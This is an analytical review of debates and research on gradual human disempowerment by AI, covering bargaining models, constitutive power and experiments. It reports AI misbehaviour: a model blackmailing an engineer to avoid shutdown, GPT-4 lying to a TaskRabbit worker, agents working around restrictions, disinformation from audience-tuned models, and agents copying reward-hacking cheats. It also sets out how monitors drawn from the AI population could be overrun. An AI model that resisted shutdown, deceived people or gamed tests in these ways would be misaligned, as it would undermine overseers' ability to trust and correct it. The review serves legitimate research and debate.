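Davidson takes people's preferences as given in claiming that they would control culture by paying for it. Kulveit answers that culture largely produces those preferences, as theorists of constitutive power argued about politics. Whoever makes most of the culture therefore helps determine what customers will ask for. Being rich gives little protection against this influence. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. In his view, they influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer.

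Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. He also expects bad ideas to hurt those who hold them. In his view, people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. Ownership did not reassure Duvenaud, because people already own the companies that produce clickbait, and those companies compete to produce more of it.

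Copying successful people works only if others can recognise success. Someone who can't put down his phone is plainly worse off, and his friends may learn from him. But a belief that makes its holders rich for thirty years and then powerless would pass Davidson's test for a generation. David Krueger, another co-author, fears this kind of belief. His main worry is that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible will win, not that governments will fail to pay a basic income.

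### Whether the powerful would stop in time

Davidson's best argument is that, if alignment works, it is hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would let themselves lose everything. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. These people could then ask truthful AI advisers where events are heading. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement.

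Krueger argued that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI system then does as it likes. Once some leaders accepted, others would have to follow or lose their position well before the hundred years were up. Agreements to stop would also run into disputes over how to share the gains, because no division is obviously correct. Davidson objected that an AI system that did as it liked would be misaligned, since a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that continued to represent him. Krueger disagreed, arguing that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI and give it power even if they knew how to build something safer.

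His true objection, he said, was that safe systems will probably perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competition would then keep companies from using the safe ones, just as it made the boards in Critch's story give up their meetings. This objection also weakens another of Davidson's arguments, that moderately misaligned AI would not last, because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on improving it. That would help only if companies adopted the improvements.

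Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them, and they adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as not caring what happens in twenty years. Companies stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects because it makes them look bad. Rival countries can't verify each other's systems, because none will let another's AI inspect its secrets until someone has verified that AI too. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely, because companies would need truthful AI for their own use and such large cultural changes usually take generations.

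Neither side disputes that human wages could vanish or that most people could lose influence. They disagree about the small group that would keep it. Davidson is right if members of this group direct their institutions' AI, if their wants stay recognisably their own, and if making AI safe requires little sacrifice from them. Krueger and his colleagues are right if even one of these conditions fails badly and permanently for nearly everyone in the group. Nobody has good evidence about the first two conditions. The third is an engineering question that companies will answer as they build AI.

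Krueger also pointed out that a danger can be less likely than a coup and still be worth preventing, and Davidson amended his post in response. Davidson noted that power could become concentrated without anyone grabbing it, if the owners of capital let competition run. That outcome has a structural explanation too. An ordinary citizen might hardly notice the difference between power concentration and gradual disempowerment, but the remedies differ. Spreading the ownership of capital would counter power concentration directly, but it would do less against a process in which the owners also lost power.

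### A bargain between people and AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, formally modeled the claim about being needed. People and AI divide one unit of resources. People's share *x* is worth 1 − e^(−*sx*) to them, where *s* measures how productive resources are when people use them. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1), and *s* was 1. If AI raises *s* to 4, people can be as well off as before with a quarter of the resources, since 4 × ¼ = 1.

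The AI's independence *θ* is the fraction of its full output it could produce without human help. An AI that does not care about people can give them a share *x* and use the remaining 1 − *x* at full productivity, or keep everything and work at productivity *θ*. It will therefore never give them more than 1 − *θ*.

| Independence *θ* | Most the AI would give up | Enough for people, who need 25%? |
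|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 30% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20% | No |
| 1 | 0% | No |

A "yes" means only that a good bargain is possible. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get just enough to keep them working or what they could have kept without an agreement, whichever is more. Dependence determines the answers. The table leaves out the AI's capability because it multiplies both of the AI's options equally.

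People also have leverage if they can do damage. In this example, they would need to be able to destroy more than 25% of what a fully independent AI could produce with all the resources. Being able to destroy 30 units of output would be enough if the AI could produce 100, but far too little if it could produce 1,000.

Once people have lost both kinds of leverage, they depend on the AI's care for them. Mohseni represents this care as the weight *α* that the AI gives to human welfare, with 1 − *α* left for its own goal. With *s* fixed at 4, *α* must be at least 0.28 if a unit of resources yields 1 unit of the AI's goal, 0.80 if it yields 10, and 0.98 if it yields 100. Mohseni warns that the exact values depend on the units. The weight need not approach 1 if *s* grows as fast as the AI's capability, but Mohseni doubts that *s* could keep pace forever, because people will always need some land,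 food and energy.

AI systems that care about people also have to survive competition with those that don't. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half the misaligned systems and confiscate 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, less than the 20% that aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread. If the monitors confiscate 50%, the expected penalty is 25% and misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the same AI population, misaligned systems take over once they exceed 20% of it, because too few honest monitors remain.

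Mohseni's result partly supports both sides. Being needed can't replace alignment, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but enough alignment keeps people safe, as Davidson says. If AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is the group that controls the AI, and *α* is how much that group cares about everyone else. A government that controls the chip supply keeps its own leverage, but that control doesn't protect people who have no say in the government.

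The conclusions depend on Mohseni's assumptions. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, which might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. An AI that had no use for what people own could also leave them alone. And because the model measures how well off people are, a comfortable population with no influence at all would count as a success.

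Disempowerment may not require competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system constrained to serve human welfare, with no rivals, could find it rational to manage people's power to overrule it until that power was only formal. If so, ending the race between companies would remove one cause of disempowerment but not this one.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring influence by counting decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. For example, on a planning board of five people that decides by majority, any three can settle a question, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, all human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is still all human, although nothing can pass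 without at least one person's vote. If AI systems take a third seat, they can settle questions without any human votes, and the two remaining people can't form a majority on their own.

Each change replaces one member, and only the last lets AI decide without people. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want governments to track these coalitions over time and set minimum levels of human participation for matters such as war and critical infrastructure. They also note that people can lose influence without losing seats, if AI systems choose the options that reach the board. In the end state of their measure, a single minimal coalition can decide everything. That coalition could consist of AI systems or a few generals, so researchers have to look at its members to tell disempowerment from power concentration.

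*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index of disempowerment for one person who relies on an AI adviser. It compares what she could have achieved alone with what she achieves with the advice, judged by the goals she started with. The paper leaves changes in her goals for future work. Mohseni's model also treats people's wants as fixed, so neither the index nor the model can yet be used to test Kulveit's reply to Davidson that the wants themselves would change.

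### A doubtful start and a quiet public

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, disputes the first of the six claims. It cites a study of 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. It also cites a survey in which the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The essay concludes that institutions were drifting away from ordinary people well before AI could have caused it, so there may be less capacity to correct the drift than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

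Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't regard present systems as just, only as aligned to some degree, and their argument can hold even if that degree is low. Gilens and Page's finding may even support it. If votes have counted for so little, Americans' prosperity must owe more to something else, and being needed as workers and customers may be one cause. The finding weakens the view, found in *How to Count AIs*, that the vote will protect people later.

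Jedlička thinks this account, like Kasirzadeh's, underestimates how much people would resist. He expects automation to divide society. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI would defend it, while people who had lost work or independence would organise against it. Many of these opponents would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because he expects countries to respond differently.

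Duvenaud agrees that people would protest, and argues that governments would restrict their freedom because of it. He would add that competition harms countries that keep people in charge. That depends on how much those countries lose by doing so, and on whether others can use those losses to gain power over them. A large bloc that grew somewhat more slowly might remain rich and safe for a very long time. Jedlička's criticism is therefore stronger against the claim that disempowerment would be permanent everywhere than against the claim that it would happen in many places.

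### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence through required human oversight and progressive taxes on AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates that can represent them in fast negotiations. They also call for research on aligning whole systems of people and AI, a field that hardly exists yet. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from what people want to keep controlling and argues that they might be able to do so without directly controlling the AI. For example, a town could let an AI system run its water supply but still decide for itself whether to build on the common.

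Davidson identified a drawback of required oversight. If AI makes better decisions than people do, people lose out whenever they insist on deciding for themselves, and a country that insists often may fall behind. He would rather protect people's income. He suggests that the state give everyone a sum of money, funded by taxes on AI, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. With $500,000 each and a return of 4% after inflation, people would have $20,000 a year without needing a parliament to approve it annually. They would still need a state that respected their property, and $20,000 would buy much less if land and energy tripled in price.

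Waiting until the problem is clearer, as Davidson advises, could weaken people's bargaining position. In Mohseni's model, a promise about how AI will treat people later is the result of a bargain, so its terms depend on how much power each party had when they made it. Voters who can still strike, and whose taxes the government still needs, could get better terms for an endowment than their children could once strikes and taxes no longer mattered.

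## Constitutive power applied to AI, 2020 to 2026

In Mohseni's bargain between people and AI, both parties already know what they want. Other scholars have asked how AI helps form people's wants, the categories they think in and the choices they notice. They are applying the idea of constitutive power, which explained how the girl in the car-centred town came to want a car. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben uses "constitutive power" differently, to mean the power to found a legal order.

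Much work on governing AI still treats power as something an actor uses to get its way. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from Weber to define power as "the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours". In their account, power becomes dangerously concentrated when AI lets a small group acquire it, the group uses it to disempower most people, and nobody can reverse the result. Their account covers propaganda, since rulers could use AI to control what people believe, but it still requires an actor who exercises that control. According to MINT Lab's *Chapter on AI and Power in Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, the philosopher Seth Lazar likewise describes AI as a means for some people to exercise power over others.

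Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, count certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They mean this as a claim about what the systems do, which doesn't require consciousness. They recognise that AI can structure people's preferences, and propose checks and balances among the four actors. But checks and balances work best when each party knows and defends its own interests, and people may see nothing to object to if an AI system has helped to form theirs.

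### One ranking and four types of power

A hypothetical example shows what each of Barnett and Duvall's four types of power adds. Suppose 300 million people get their news from an assistant that picks ten stories for each of them every morning. A local paper, the Herald, reports that the town's hospital plans to close its maternity ward.

The company behind the assistant might threaten to drop the Herald from the rankings unless it hands over its archive for free. This would be compulsory power, the type that Stead and Hobbs's definition fits best. Dahl's measure would detect it, because we could compare what the Herald does with and without the threat.

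The company could bury the story without threatening anyone. Its system ranks stories higher when several outlets have covered them, because that is an easy way to estimate accuracy, and only the Herald has covered the ward. The engineers who wrote the rule have never heard of the town. This is institutional power, which an investigator looking only for threats would miss. It can harm a pregnant woman who has never used the assistant.

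After some years the Herald depends on the assistant for readers, and the assistant depends on papers like the Herald for material, so the editor has become a supplier. She now has reason to drop a long investigation of the hospital's budget, because the assistant summarises it badly, and to oppose a law that would restrict the assistant. A new editor would have the same reasons. Barnett and Duvall would call this structural power, because her interests come from her position.

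A reader skips four stories about the council during a busy week. The assistant classifies her as someone who avoids politics and shows her recipes instead. She finds this restful and begins to describe herself as "not a political person". When the ward closes, she thinks of it as bad luck, although the council could have stopped it. This is an example of productive power. The first two types of power assume that she wants to know about the ward and that something prevents her, but she no longer wants to know.

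The remedies also differ. A court could forbid the threat, and engineers could change the ranking rule in a week. The Herald would need another source of income before its interests changed, and the reader would need a reason to doubt a description of herself that she believes. A real reader might get bored with recipes, so research is needed to establish whether an assistant has this last effect.

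Some writers use "structural power" differently from Barnett and Duvall. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) takes the term from the political economist Susan Strange, who used it to mean the power to shape the frameworks within which others operate. Writing the ranking rule would count as structural power under Strange's definition but as institutional power under Barnett and Duvall's.

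Philosophers have made a related criticism of research on fair algorithms. Kasirzadeh argued in an earlier paper that this research leaves out structural injustice in Young's sense, and Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use Young's idea to clarify what is wrong with biased AI. Suppose Sandy's landlord lets a program make his decisions, and it demands the same deposit from everyone and never misjudges who can pay. The program could pass a test of whether it treats similar applicants alike and still leave Sandy with nowhere to live.

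### Foucault in studies of AI

The best-known general treatment is *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022), by the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. It uses four kinds of power that only partly match Barnett and Duvall's. Uzuegbunam (2024), in a review of the book, gives an example of each: platforms steer their users with tailored posts (episodic power), personalised lessons make a student more capable (dispositional power), owning data gives companies and governments an advantage (systemic power), and social media influence how people see themselves and others (constitutive power).

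The lessons probably change what the student wants as well as what she can do, and most of us would approve. Showing that AI shapes people is therefore not enough to show that it harms them.

Coeckelbergh also compares AI to a choreographer who directs how people think, feel and relate to their own bodies. Babushkina (2023), in *Power, Knowledge, and AI in Political Decision-Making*, explains that he means AI creates a new infrastructure of power, based on information, which people can't escape, and not that AI has plans for them. She objects that the comparison remains a metaphor without specific implications. The metaphor is also slightly awkward, because choreographers usually do plan the movements they direct.

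Her other objection is that Coeckelbergh assumes AI produces knowledge, when its output may be false or make no sense. The same objection applies to *AI Literacy* (2026). It describes language models as a new apparatus of what Foucault called power-knowledge, on the grounds that any system of knowledge selects what people can say and who can say it with authority. But Foucault was interested in what a society treats as true. If a benefits office acts on a false summary of a man's case, the summary affects him as much as a true one would.

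D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, applies Foucault to the machine instead of its users. He treats alignment as a kind of discipline that instils norms in an AI system much as drill instils them in a soldier. He argues that current systems are not yet subjects in Foucault's sense, because they can't reflect on their own conduct and remake it. He would like future systems to have this ability, which he thinks could make them more responsible. Anyone persuaded by Carlsmith will find the proposal alarming, because a system that can revise its own norms may discard the ones its developers wanted.

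### Power-seeking without an agent

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the sociology journal *Thesis Eleven*, tries to take the word "power-seeking" away from people who worry about AI takeover. It draws on actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour and others developed to explain how things as well as people take part in social life. Latour's best-known example is the speed bump, which slows drivers as a policeman would.

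In Latour's theory, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what others do. He wrote that things may allow, encourage, suggest or block an action, and he used the term "program of action" for what a thing tends to bring about. He asked researchers to follow the connections among people and objects rather than decide in advance what either can do. He also required anyone who claims that a thing acts to point to an observable trace, such as cars slowing down at a speed bump.

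Critics say that this rule makes researchers overlook influences that leave no record, and that treating people and things alike hides who dominates whom. The article is meant to answer both criticisms by adding power-seeking to the list of what things can do. Under its definition, a thing seeks power, even without goals or plans, if it tends to extend what it now does in ways that would later give it more ability to act or more control over others. The article applies the idea to missiles and warships, and to regulations, which lawmakers extend to deal with dangers that may never arise.

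Its main example is the chatbot. Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step of improvement takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. Today's chatbot therefore always looks inferior to a future one that needs more data centres, land and water. The future one also needs more text written by people, because models trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate.

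A chatbot's growth thus depends on getting people to keep using it. The article lists features that help: human-sounding conversation, an air of authority, flattery, a memory of earlier chats, and a name and voice that the user can choose. It cites a 2026 American study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that people rated flattering chatbots as more moral and trustworthy than less flattering ones. People were also less willing to apologise for harmful behaviour after talking to the flattering chatbots.

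This account explains how dependence can arise without anyone designing it. But the new definition of power-seeking is too broad. It would include a cookbook that leaves readers wanting a sequel, since its sales pay for more cookbooks. The chatbot differs from the cookbook because its developers collect people's reactions and use them to train the next version. That explanation relies on selection, as Hendrycks's does, and doesn't require the claim that the chatbot seeks anything. The article's main contribution is to include investors, data centres and promises about the future in the same explanation as people's conversations with the chatbot.

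Carlsmith's question also remains open, because evidence that chatbots seek power in the article's sense is not evidence about whether they seek power in his sense.

### Motives and mathematics

The article does argue separately against power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair, and blackmailed him to avoid being shut down. The article argues that the model had no motive and produced words about blackmail because people have written so much about it. It adds that the model's only options in the test were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

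Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats an older story in a similar way. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep robots out, after telling him it had a vision impairment. D'Amato calls this "a lesson in instrumental rationality". But researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it of its task when it lost track.

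These details make both stories weak evidence of what models would do if left alone, but they don't show that the models had no goals. Researchers gave GPT-4 its task, but GPT-4 came up with the lie, and the lie helped with the task. The fact that a model calculates which words are likely to come next doesn't settle the matter either, since AlphaGo chooses its moves by calculation and still counts as an agent.

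By late 2026, evidence no longer came only from tests designed to produce bad behaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it could have stopped. This looks like persistence in a task but doesn't show that Claude wanted power.

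The article's doubts about what language models can do have held up less well. It cites evidence that they are poorly suited to solving open mathematical questions without human help. A month before the article appeared, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In October, a Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some logic problems are. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), the model found the core algorithm with no human input. The article also mentions theoretical limits on what computers can calculate, but nobody has shown that people can exceed them.

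The analysis of chatbots holds despite these mistakes, because a chatbot can make people dependent whether or not it has motives, and a more capable one would probably do so more effectively. But the two accounts are compatible, since the same system could shape what people want and also pursue goals of its own.

### What 81 papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give the best evidence that research on existential risk neglects structure. For *AI going rogue?*, they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024. They found 233 papers, and 81 remained after they removed 45 duplicates and the papers that didn't focus on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They noted how it defined AI, how it handled dates and probabilities, and which material and social conditions it discussed.

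Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable share referred to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without showing how a machine would acquire them. Numerical estimates of risk were very common. Hardly any paper discussed the chips, money, companies and politics on which AI depends, and AI usually appeared as an agent whose abilities simply grow. One exception, by Leggett, compares AI that has escaped control to a corporate market that already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

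Bareis and colleagues suggest that readers of such papers ask whether the argument slides from existing AI to a hypothetical general intelligence, who owns the infrastructure, and whether the authors gain from drawing attention to the danger. They conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to speculative "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Bahrami (2025) similarly warns in *AIgemony* that theories about the end of human dominance may distract us from the people and companies that have influence now.

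The review supports its finding about neglect much better than its conclusion about plausibility. A researcher can ignore chips and investors and still be right that a capable agent would be dangerous. Chip shortages might delay such an agent, and competition among investors might bring it sooner. The method also left out most of the structural accounts, because Christiano and Critch published theirs as forum posts and *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared after the search. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't seem to cover all scientific views in the field.

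### Whether the theory predicts anything

Sceptics ask what would count as evidence against Foucault, and the same question applies here. If people like what an assistant shows them, a theorist can say that it has formed their tastes, and if they complain, that power always meets resistance. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* makes such claims even harder to test by letting researchers infer power-seeking from a future that has left no traces yet. It argues that investors and regulators already act on imagined futures, so a method confined to present traces would miss part of what drives AI. This is a good reason to study how predictions affect what people do now, but not a reason to believe them.

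*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), which also applies Foucault to alignment, accepts a stricter standard, under which researchers must demonstrate each mechanism again in each new domain. For the news assistant, they could run an experiment in which the company classes randomly chosen readers as people who avoid politics and leaves a second group alone. Suppose 60% of each group want local political news at the start, and a year later 45% of the first group and still 60% of the second do. Both groups then receive the same mix of stories for six months. If the first group returns to about 60%, the effect lasted only as long as the treatment. If it stays near 45%, the assistant has changed what those readers want.

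*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that making a choice tends to change people's later preferences most when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. This suggests that the lasting drop should be largest among readers who had no firm interest or dislike to begin with. If it were just as large among readers with firm preferences, the explanation would need revising.

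Such an experiment would miss changes that affect everyone at once, because the second group still talks to the first, lives in the same town and reads what is left of the Herald. To detect those changes, researchers would have to compare whole towns or countries, which differ in many other ways, as Gary and East Chicago did.

### Judging a harm that changes the judge

Even if the experiment works and the reader has changed, we still have to decide whether she is worse off. For example, she might rate her say in local affairs and her ease from 0 to 10. Before she uses the assistant, she scores 9 for say and 3 for ease. Afterwards, she scores 3 for say and 9 for ease. At first she gives her say a weight of 8 and her ease a weight of 2, but later she reverses the weights.

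| | By her old standards | By her new standards |
|---|---|---|
| Life before the assistant | 78 | 42 |
| Life after the assistant | 42 | 78 |

A survey of her satisfaction will record 78 both times. Her earlier self would think she had suffered a serious loss, but she would now hate to go back. If this happened to everyone permanently, it might be a catastrophe by the earlier standards, though it would count as progress by the new ones.

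It isn't obvious whether to judge by the old standards or the new ones. If we always use the old ones, we have to count it as a loss when people give up their ancestors' prejudices, but if we always use the new ones, any influence that succeeds completely is harmless by definition. Lukes would ask what she would have chosen independently of the assistant's power, but in that case she would have grown up under some other influence.

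One solution is to judge how AI changes people's preferences instead of judging the preferences that result. Kanwal and Tran want AI's influence to leave people with values that are coherent, grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection. They also want limits on manipulation, and for people to become better able to cope with uncertainty. They separate preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. If the reader still values taking part in her town's affairs but reads only recipes, she can use the deeper preference to criticise the shallower one.

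This works less well if the deeper layer has changed too. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* draws on what Foucault called pastoral power, which guides people by looking after them, so they experience it as care and don't recognise it as power. A reader whose assistant has been patient and kind for ten years may endorse the assistant on reflection, but it may have helped shape how she reflects.

Some researchers avoid the problem by starting from protected goods. Bajgar and Horenovsky, whose work Bareis and colleagues mention, propose basing AI safety on negative human rights, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. This standard doesn't depend on how people feel, so a massacre would violate it even if the survivors had learned to approve. But a comfortable population that had stopped wanting any influence might keep all of these rights, so the standard misses the harm that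 theorists of constitutive power worry about most.

In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg builds on Young's idea of shared responsibility to argue that we have a shared duty to examine AI by the standard of justice and to keep examining the standards themselves. That seems the most promising answer, because it allows people to correct old prejudices without accepting every change as an improvement. But it requires critics whose views have different origins. People who use a rival assistant, or none, can tell the reader what she no longer notices. If everyone uses the same assistant, their agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

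Constitutive power could also contribute to an outcome that anyone would call a catastrophe. People who had stopped caring about their say in public life might not try to regain it until food or energy ran short. We could then condemn the outcome without deciding which of the reader's two selves was right.

### What anyone could do about it

If every system that people use shapes them to some extent, telling companies to stop influencing their users won't help. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, calls for democratic regulation instead of technical fixes, but does not specify what to regulate. *Agentic AI* (2026) identifies three things that any AI agent needs and that people can struggle over: the infrastructure it runs on, the data it reasons from, and the objective it optimises. For the news assistant, a regulator could ask why the objective is time spent reading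 and who could object when the company chose it.

Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, offer the most detailed procedure. An institutional logic is a shared pattern of beliefs and practices that defines what counts as reasonable. In a market, for instance, a decision is reasonable if it makes money, while in a profession it has to meet experts' standards. Their five-step procedure is meant to identify which logics guide the many decisions behind alignment, such as who rates a model's answers and what instructions the raters follow.

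1. Identify the logics at work, from documents, word counts or interviews.
2. Check whether a secondary logic, such as ethics, really guides decisions or merely decorates them. It is more likely to be real if it lasts, affects core practices, and comes with a way to settle conflicts with profit.
3. Ask how the finished system will affect a field with its own logics, such as education.
4. Ask how outside pressures change the organisation's own decisions.
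5. List the harms that these logics tend to produce, and check which of them the actual deployment encourages or prevents.

One hypothetical case applies the idea of constitutive power to a university that buys an AI tutor from a company. The company controls the training data, the safety principles and the tests, while the university can adjust little more than the tutor's instructions and who has access. Both institutions already care about market success, so the tutor could strengthen that motive at the expense of academic ones. If the tutor replaces graduate students who teach, they lose income and training. If those students instead decide when and how to use it, and academics oversee it, much of this harm may not occur.

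The university could write this advice into the contract. A trade union unfamiliar with institutional logics would also think of much of it. The procedure's main contribution is its second and third steps, which direct attention to how a company's idea of good teaching might become the university's. Because the case is hypothetical, it doesn't show whether two analysts who followed the steps would reach the same answer.

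Kanwal and Tran make the more ambitious proposal of treating alignment as the control of how people's preferences develop over time. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, and that we often think they should. But whoever controlled how everyone's preferences develop would have the kind of power the theory warns about, and would have shaped the preferences of the people meant to hold them to account.

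A safer approach is to protect people's ability to change course, which was also Foucault's late answer to the problem of domination. The reader could see that the assistant has classed her as someone who avoids politics, delete that label, compare her ten stories with a neighbour's, and move to another service without losing her history. No official would have to decide how much she ought to care about the council. These options would help her only if she sometimes used them and the Herald still reported on the ward.

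## Tests in experiments, usage data and labour markets

A structural account of harm makes two testable predictions. The same agents should behave differently when their arrangement or incentives change, and different agents in the same arrangement should produce much the same result. At the crossing hidden by a bend, a council could test the first prediction by straightening the road and seeing whether the same drivers hit fewer pedestrians. It could test the second by leaving the road alone and seeing whether next year's drivers hit about as many as this year's.

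Both tests are hard to run on a whole society, but AI agents make them easy to run on a small scale. An experimenter can start a thousand copies of one model, give half of them an extra sentence, and attribute any difference between the two groups to that sentence. The experimenter can then put another company's model in the same position.

### Training models on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) changed the incentives by training language models on an audience's preferences. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, each write pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. Another language model, playing 20 different people, chose the message it preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained the writer on the majority's choices. In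 a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They did not reward lying, and the instructions told the models to stay truthful.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After Qwen was trained with the audience's comments, its posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case, the post said a bombing had killed 80 people, while the source article reported at least 78 deaths. El and Zou describe the change as a rise of 189%, which is correct, but such posts were still rare. On the same task, the share of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

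The paper's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26% in that task, so its gain in votes still came with more disinformation.

The experiment supports Christiano and Hendrycks's shared claim that selecting for a measurable result can favour traits nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence about competition between companies. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, so the experiment didn't show an honest company losing business to a dishonest one. We also don't know how much an honest company would have lost. Fewer than 5% of the trained Qwen's posts contained disinformation, so even if each of those posts turned a certain defeat into a victory, they would account for less than 5 of the 7.5 points it gained. A company that filtered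 out the false posts could have kept at least a third of the advantage.

In sales, the simpler training method left Qwen's success rate almost unchanged, but misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of its pitches. Some of the dishonesty may therefore come from the training itself and bring no reward. El and Zou checked one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded anyone.

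### A cheat in the shared file

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The experiments varied what the models could see, but not the models themselves. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test could be passed only with a wrong answer. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

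Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some problems might lead agents to cheat whether or not they see a teammate do it, so Vaid also planted the same cheat in the file and varied only its label. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents cheated, but this fell to 68% with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

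In the first round, when the file was still empty and so held no examples, 33% of team members cheated. The cause was one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and did not read the sentence.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others never did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other.

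The results strongly support the first structural prediction, since the same model under the same rule cheated rarely or nearly always depending on what was in a file. Support for the second is weaker. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model and both small open models that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat. Replacing the agents with Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore have stopped the spread. That may not hold elsewhere, because another team, cited by Vaid, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The arrangement triggers cheating only in agents with some disposition to cheat.

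Catching cheating did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment without labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A company could do this without losing anything to its rivals, so the problem is much easier to fix than a race between companies.

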